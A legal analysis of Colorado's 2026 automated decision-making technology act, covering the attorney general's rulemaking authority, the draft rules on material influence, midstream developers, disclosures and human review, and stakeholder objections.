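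The power over the definition of "materially influence" is the most important addition, since this definition determines which systems the act covers. The presumptions of 2024 protected companies that had complied, but a presumption under section 6-1-1706(5)(b) could count against a company. For example, the attorney general might adopt a rule presuming that a score materially influences a hiring decision if the employer automatically rejects everyone below a cutoff, unless the employer shows otherwise. But the statute requires that the output be more than a trivial factor in the decision and that it affect the outcome. A presumption that ignored either requirement would conflict with the definition.

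### Which law applied after 30 June 2026

The repeal of the 2024 act and most of its replacement take effect on 1 January 2027. The 2026 act does not move the 2024 act's start date of 30 June 2026 again, and the new law applies only to decisions made on or after 1 January. As the acts are written, then, the 2024 duties came into force on 30 June and last until the end of December. Zweifel-Keegan's description of the 2024 act as "never implemented" is fair as an account of practice, but wrong if taken to mean that the act never took effect.

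For six months, deployers in Colorado have had a legal duty to run risk programs and complete impact assessments, with no rules to explain either. No one has been able to enforce these duties, because only the attorney general could sue and the order of 27 April forbids it. Later enforcement is also very unlikely. For any day of 2026 to fall outside the protected period, the court would have to rule on xAI's motion by 16 December, and xAI had not filed the motion by mid-November.

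### The permissive power that starts in January

The legislature wanted rules to be ready before the new duties began, so it brought a few provisions into force as soon as Polis signed the bill on 14 May. In part 17, these are sections 6-1-1704(4), 6-1-1705(3) and 6-1-1706(6). The first two are the mandatory grants of rulemaking power. Section 6-1-1706(6) instead preserves the ability of parties to bring others into a lawsuit. The permissive rulemaking power, in section 6-1-1706(5), does not start until 1 January 2027.

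This looks like a numbering mistake. A provision about joining parties to lawsuits does not help prepare for January, unlike the insurance commissioner's power to make rules on insurers' notices and the money for the Department of Law, which also took effect at once. Still, no source explains the choice, and the text can operate as written.

As written, it leaves the attorney general able to make rules during 2026 on disclosures after an adverse outcome and on consumer rights, but not on developer documentation, notices before a decision or the meaning of "materially influence". The office needs another source of authority for rules on those three subjects. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, which accompanied the August notice, cites both section 6-1-1706(5) and the old grant, section 6-1-1707 "as enacted by SB24-205".

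The department gives no reason for citing a section that the legislature has voted to repeal. The most likely reason is that the old grant remains in force until the end of December and covers months that the new one does not. The department could also just be acting cautiously. It cites the same section for its chatbot rules, which implement a separate 2026 law that is also in part 17.

The old grant is a doubtful substitute. It allows rules for implementing "this part 17", and until January most of part 17 is still the 2024 text. Rules about the developer duties that begin in 2027 would implement provisions that are not yet in force. The old grant also expires on the day those duties begin, when section 6-1-1707 becomes a provision on liability for discrimination. The office could argue that section 6-1-1706(5) will support the rules from that day. But the state APA requires statutory authority,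 which suggests that the power must exist when the agency acts. The older general power in section 6-1-108(1) might authorize the rules in the meantime, if a court accepts the office's broad reading of it.

The office could avoid the problem by adopting the mandatory rules by 1 January and the rest shortly afterward under section 6-1-1706(5), since the state APA gives it until 24 April 2027 to finish. Companies would then start the year without rules on which systems the act covers. xAI and the attorney general might also disagree about which adoption was the "final" one that starts the 28 days.

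## The rules drafted in 2026 and the dispute over their reach

The attorney general's rules for the 2026 act and for a second law, the Chatbot Safety Act, will enter the Code of Colorado Regulations as 4 CCR 904-6. The office took informal comments on both laws from 15 June to 13 July 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026). On 11 August it published a full draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. The office promised a revised draft by 23 September, but this interim draft is dated 6 October, which left twenty days for comments before the hearing on 26 October.

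No final text had appeared by early December, so the interim draft is the latest version. Like the August draft, it gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. It adds a rule on material influence as Rule 6, which moves disclosures after an adverse outcome from Rule 6 to Rule 7 and consumer rights from Rule 7 to Rule 8.

### Material influence

Under the 2026 act, an output materially influences a decision if it is "a non-de minimis factor" in the decision and "affects the outcome", for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The August draft had no rule on material influence. The Colorado Department of Law offered two standards in its hearing notice and asked which to adopt.

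Standard 1 stayed close to the ordinary meaning of "de minimis". A factor was de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it did not qualify merely because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor was de minimis if it was "not a substantial factor", which could be the case if independent factors "played a significantly larger role".

Both standards contained the same presumption. It applied to an output, such as a rank or score, if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, and it was consistent with the result. The standards differed in what a company could prove to rebut the presumption.

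Suppose a hiring manager reads an applicant's file, sees an AI ranking that puts the applicant near the bottom, and rejects her. The presumption applies under either standard. To rebut it under Standard 1, the employer would have to show that the manager reached the decision independently of the ranking. A note written before the manager saw the ranking would be enough, but the manager's word that the file was decisive probably would not.

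Under Standard 2 the employer could rely on the file itself. The manager reviewed substantial information besides the ranking, the information supported a rejection, and the manager had the authority and the knowledge to decide. That would probably be enough. Small changes to the facts show where the two standards diverge:

| What the manager did | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded a rejection, then checked the ranking | Probably outside the act | Probably outside the act |
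| Read the file and the ranking, then rejected her | Probably covered | Probably outside the act |
| Skimmed the file and followed the ranking | Covered | Covered |

The employer owes the applicant a disclosure, and perhaps a human review, only if the act covers the decision. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips expected the choice to determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools fell under the law. The privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026) thought companies would find Standard 2 easier to satisfy.

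The department kept Standard 2 in October, a choice Crenshaw welcomed on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. He says the interim draft also lets a company rebut the presumption with a consistently applied cut-off or other evidence from the time of the decision. He still wants the department to drop the condition that the output be "consistent with the outcome". He argues that it confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool, and every agreement then counts against the company.

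This is not a strong argument that the rule is invalid, because the act expressly allows "presumptions" about material influence, and any presumption infers an unproved fact from others that make it likely. The practical complaint is stronger, because an employer has thirty days after a rejection to send the disclosure and so would need evidence about each rejected applicant before anyone had complained.

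The definition that the Chamber supports is the more vulnerable part of the rule. An AI score that accounts for a fifth of a hiring decision is not trivial, but under Standard 2 it could count as de minimis because the rest of the evidence played a much larger role. The 2024 act also used "substantial factor" as its test of coverage, and the legislature replaced that test.

Suppose the manager had planned to interview the applicant but rejected them after seeing the ranking. Although the ranking changed the outcome, the employer could still point to the file, its consistency with the rejection, and the manager's authority and knowledge. A consumer group could cite *Gessler* and argue that the rule excludes decisions the statute covers. The department would reply that the act lets it clarify how the definition applies, and that it consulted Colorado interpretations of "de minimis". It would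 also have to explain its authority to adopt the rule before 1 January, when its specific power to clarify this term begins.

Some companies wanted a far narrower test. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) contrasted Colorado's threshold with California's, which covers only tools that "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. It asked for a presumption that the act does not cover general-purpose tools when a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the tool's output. The attorney general could not adopt California's test by rule because the Colorado legislature chose a lower threshold.

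### Midstream developers

Many companies build an AI product around another company's system and sell the result. If both the component and the finished product are covered ADMT, the August draft calls such a company a "midstream developer," a term the act does not use. Under Rule 4.2, a midstream developer whose customers configure the product further would have to "reasonably obtain" the component developer's documentation and make it available to the deployers and developers it supplies. As specific authority for this rule, the draft cites only the permissive power in section 6-1-1706(5) and the expiring 2024 grant.

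The case for the rule is that these companies are already developers, since each sells its own covered system. The act requires developers to tell deployers about a system's known limitations and the categories of its training data. A company that sells a hiring tool built on someone else's language model can hardly do this well without the model maker's documents.

But the act requires a developer to document its own system for deployers, not to collect another company's documents or supply them to a third developer. The duty to describe training data also applies only "to the extent known", while the rule would require the company to find out more. That resembles the mistake in *Sanger v. Dennis*, where the agency added a condition that was not in the text. The attorney general would have a stronger legal basis for a rule requiring a midstream developer to include what it already knows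 about the component in its own documentation.

The August wording also refers to developer documentation under section 6-1-1704, but that section covers disclosures by deployers, and the developer's duties are in section 6-1-1702. The accompanying example, about an application built on outside language models, extends the duty to "any ADMT" used as a component, although the rule applies only to covered ADMT. A general-purpose model may not be covered, and its maker may have no developer documentation to hand over.

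The department also asked in August whether it should regulate vendors that run a system on a deployer's behalf, an arrangement that the act "does not explicitly contemplate". If a vendor is neither a developer nor a deployer, the act imposes no duty on it that a rule could clarify.

### Reasons, scores and named sources

The August draft would require considerably more than the act does in disclosures after an adverse outcome. It cites two powers: the attorney general must write rules on those disclosures and may write rules on the whole act.

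Rule 6.4 requires the disclosure to state specifically the "principal reason(s)" for the outcome. Citing the company's internal standards would not be enough, but citing "credit score and length of employment" would. If a reason rested on a score, the deployer must also disclose the score. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant who has to pay a larger deposit is told that the landlord's system rated her risk of damaging property at 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score.

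The best argument for requiring reasons is that people need them to use their other rights. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed on 24 October, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argued that affected people cannot challenge a decision unless they can identify its grounds. The mandatory grant is also a reason to set standards for describing the technology's role so that consumers can understand it.

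Even so, this is probably the draft's clearest departure from the statute. The department could argue that reasons are part of the technology's role, but one of its own examples undermines that argument. In it, an employer tells a rejected candidate that an automated score counted as much as her interviewers' scores, which explains the technology's role but not why she scored badly. A rule could fairly require that much detail about the role, but a separate duty to explain the outcome would bring back the "principal reasons" requirement that the legislature dropped from the 2024 act.

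The August draft's requirement to name data sources is easier to defend. A deployer must identify each data broker, court, school or other source by name, including the original source behind a broker. The act requires disclosure, on request, of the "types, categories, and sources of personal data used". It lists "sources" separately from "categories", which most naturally refers to categories of data, such as medical history. This weakens Crenshaw's argument that the word "categories" would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source.

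His objection to the October version, Rule 7.6, is stronger. The rule presumes that a deployer knows where its vendor got its data and, if the data came from a broker, where the broker got it. A small landlord that buys tenant scores may have no way to find out. The August draft required the additional information only "to the extent the Deployer receives the necessary information from the Developer", and a presumption of knowledge fits poorly with that limit.

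The drafts also treat scores, rankings and predictions as personal data that a person can obtain through the separate right of access. Crenshaw would give people only the categories of data behind a score, because a disclosed score could help someone reverse-engineer a fraud or credit model. The October draft confirms that people cannot demand correction of a score. The act itself creates that exclusion, which weakens the Chamber's case on access, because the legislature would have had little reason to exclude scores from correction if they were not personal data.

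If the deployer does not hold the relevant data, the October draft gives it fifteen days to list every third party that does, with instructions for contacting each. The Chamber wants deployers to have forty-five days and to name only their direct supplier. The act includes a right to instructions for obtaining data, which supports requiring a list of this kind, but not necessarily one that covers the whole supply chain.

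Parts of the August draft would reduce duplication, as the mandatory grant allows. A lender that already sends an adverse action notice under federal credit law could add the information Colorado requires about the system and consumer rights to that notice instead of sending a second disclosure.

### Human review

Crenshaw describes the act as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, but the definition also requires the reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence. The department cites its mandatory power over consumer rights, which is already in force, as specific authority for its rule on review.

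Rule 7.7 in the August version sets the conditions for a "meaningful" review. Whenever feasible, the reviewer must be someone who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did. Reviewers need training in the subject and in the system, and protection from pressure or retaliation by management. The company must finish the review within forty-five days, give specific reasons for the result, and keep a record of who did the review and what evidence was available.

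Much of this spells out the act's language on training, evidence and authority. A reviewer who risks losing their job for overruling the system has little real authority. The ban on using ADMT to help with the review is more doubtful, since a trained person can use software and still make an independent decision. It also conflicts with another part of the same rule, which allows a reviewer to correct a faulty system and run the decision again.

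The draft lists seven factors for judging whether a review is "commercially reasonable", including the harm to the person, the company's size and the cost of the review. It puts the burden of proof on the company and presumes that review is reasonable when the outcome is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. In its main example, a landlord refuses to renew a low-income tenant's lease because the system counted alleged violations that an investigation had cleared her of. The landlord would have to review her evidence unless it could prove that a review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result.

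The factors are ordinary clarification. The presumption and the burden of proof are more open to challenge, because the rulemaking power over consumer rights does not mention presumptions, while the power over "materially influence" does. The draft would also suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible". That could keep a tenant housed, but a right to reconsideration does not easily imply a right to a temporary halt.

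In another example, the rule may require too little of the reviewer. A store refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that her credit score was below the cut-off. The reviewer can stop there without examining the underlying evidence. This makes the review easy, but it may conflict with the act's requirement to consider primary evidence when it is relevant and available.

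The Chamber still considers the October version, now Rule 8.7, too prescriptive. Consumer groups complained that the draft as a whole was not prescriptive enough. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified at the hearing that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". EPIC and its partners, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, nevertheless called the proposal a positive step.

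In July, EPIC (2026) had asked for rules to close "some of the loopholes in the legislative text". The attorney general can close a loophole that comes from a vague phrase, such as "commercially reasonable", but not one that comes from a clear exemption. Standard 2, the rule on material influence, may itself create a loophole.

So far the department has responded to its critics mainly by revising the draft rules. It adopted the material-influence test that businesses preferred and confirmed the limits on correction, but it kept the provisions on named sources and the disclosure of scores. It will have to respond to the comments of 26 October when it issues the final text.

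### The request for more time

Business groups also asked at the hearing for a longer compliance period, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber proposed that duties under the rules begin at least twelve months after the final text is published, or in stages. It also wanted the department to publish an estimate of compliance costs.

A rule cannot postpone a duty in the act. From 1 January a deployer must send the statutory disclosure after an adverse outcome, and a rule excusing deployers until 2028 would conflict with that requirement. The act's taking effect does not depend on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, though Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act, publishes draft rules* gives the impression that it does.

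The attorney general can, however, postpone details that exist only in the rules, such as the forty-five-day limit on reviews. The act requires the office to "adopt" the mandatory rules by 1 January, and the state APA allows an adopted rule to take effect later. Companies would gain time to build the new procedures but would have to comply with the statute's looser terms in the meantime.

In its October letter, the department promised only restrained enforcement. The promise may have little effect in the early weeks of 2027, when the order in the xAI case will probably rule out enforcement anyway. After that, its value depends on the next attorney general, who could drop the policy. Weiser's second term ends in January, and Colorado's constitution does not allow him a third in a row.

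As a fallback, the Chamber proposed a binding version of the policy in Rule 1, with notice and a chance to cure. A permanent promise to ignore all but egregious violations would nearly repeal the act's lesser duties, but a temporary notice period would be easier to justify. IRMI's *Colorado Automated Decision Making Law Enforcement Liability and Exceptions* describes cases in which the attorney general "is not required to provide a cure period", which leaves the attorney general room to offer one voluntarily. Courts may also treat a cure within sixty days of written notice as a reason to reduce a penalty.

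### House Bill 26-1426

House Bill 26-1426, a separate measure, addresses the weak legal position of companies that rely on agency guidance. It provides for opinion letters, petitions to review rules, and a defense for those who rely on guidance in good faith. If it applies to the attorney general's AI rules, an employer could use an opinion letter to find out whether a particular ranking tool falls under the act, and the defense could protect the employer if a court later disagreed. The enforcement letter would be a poor basis for that defense because it covers which violations the office will pursue first, not how to comply.
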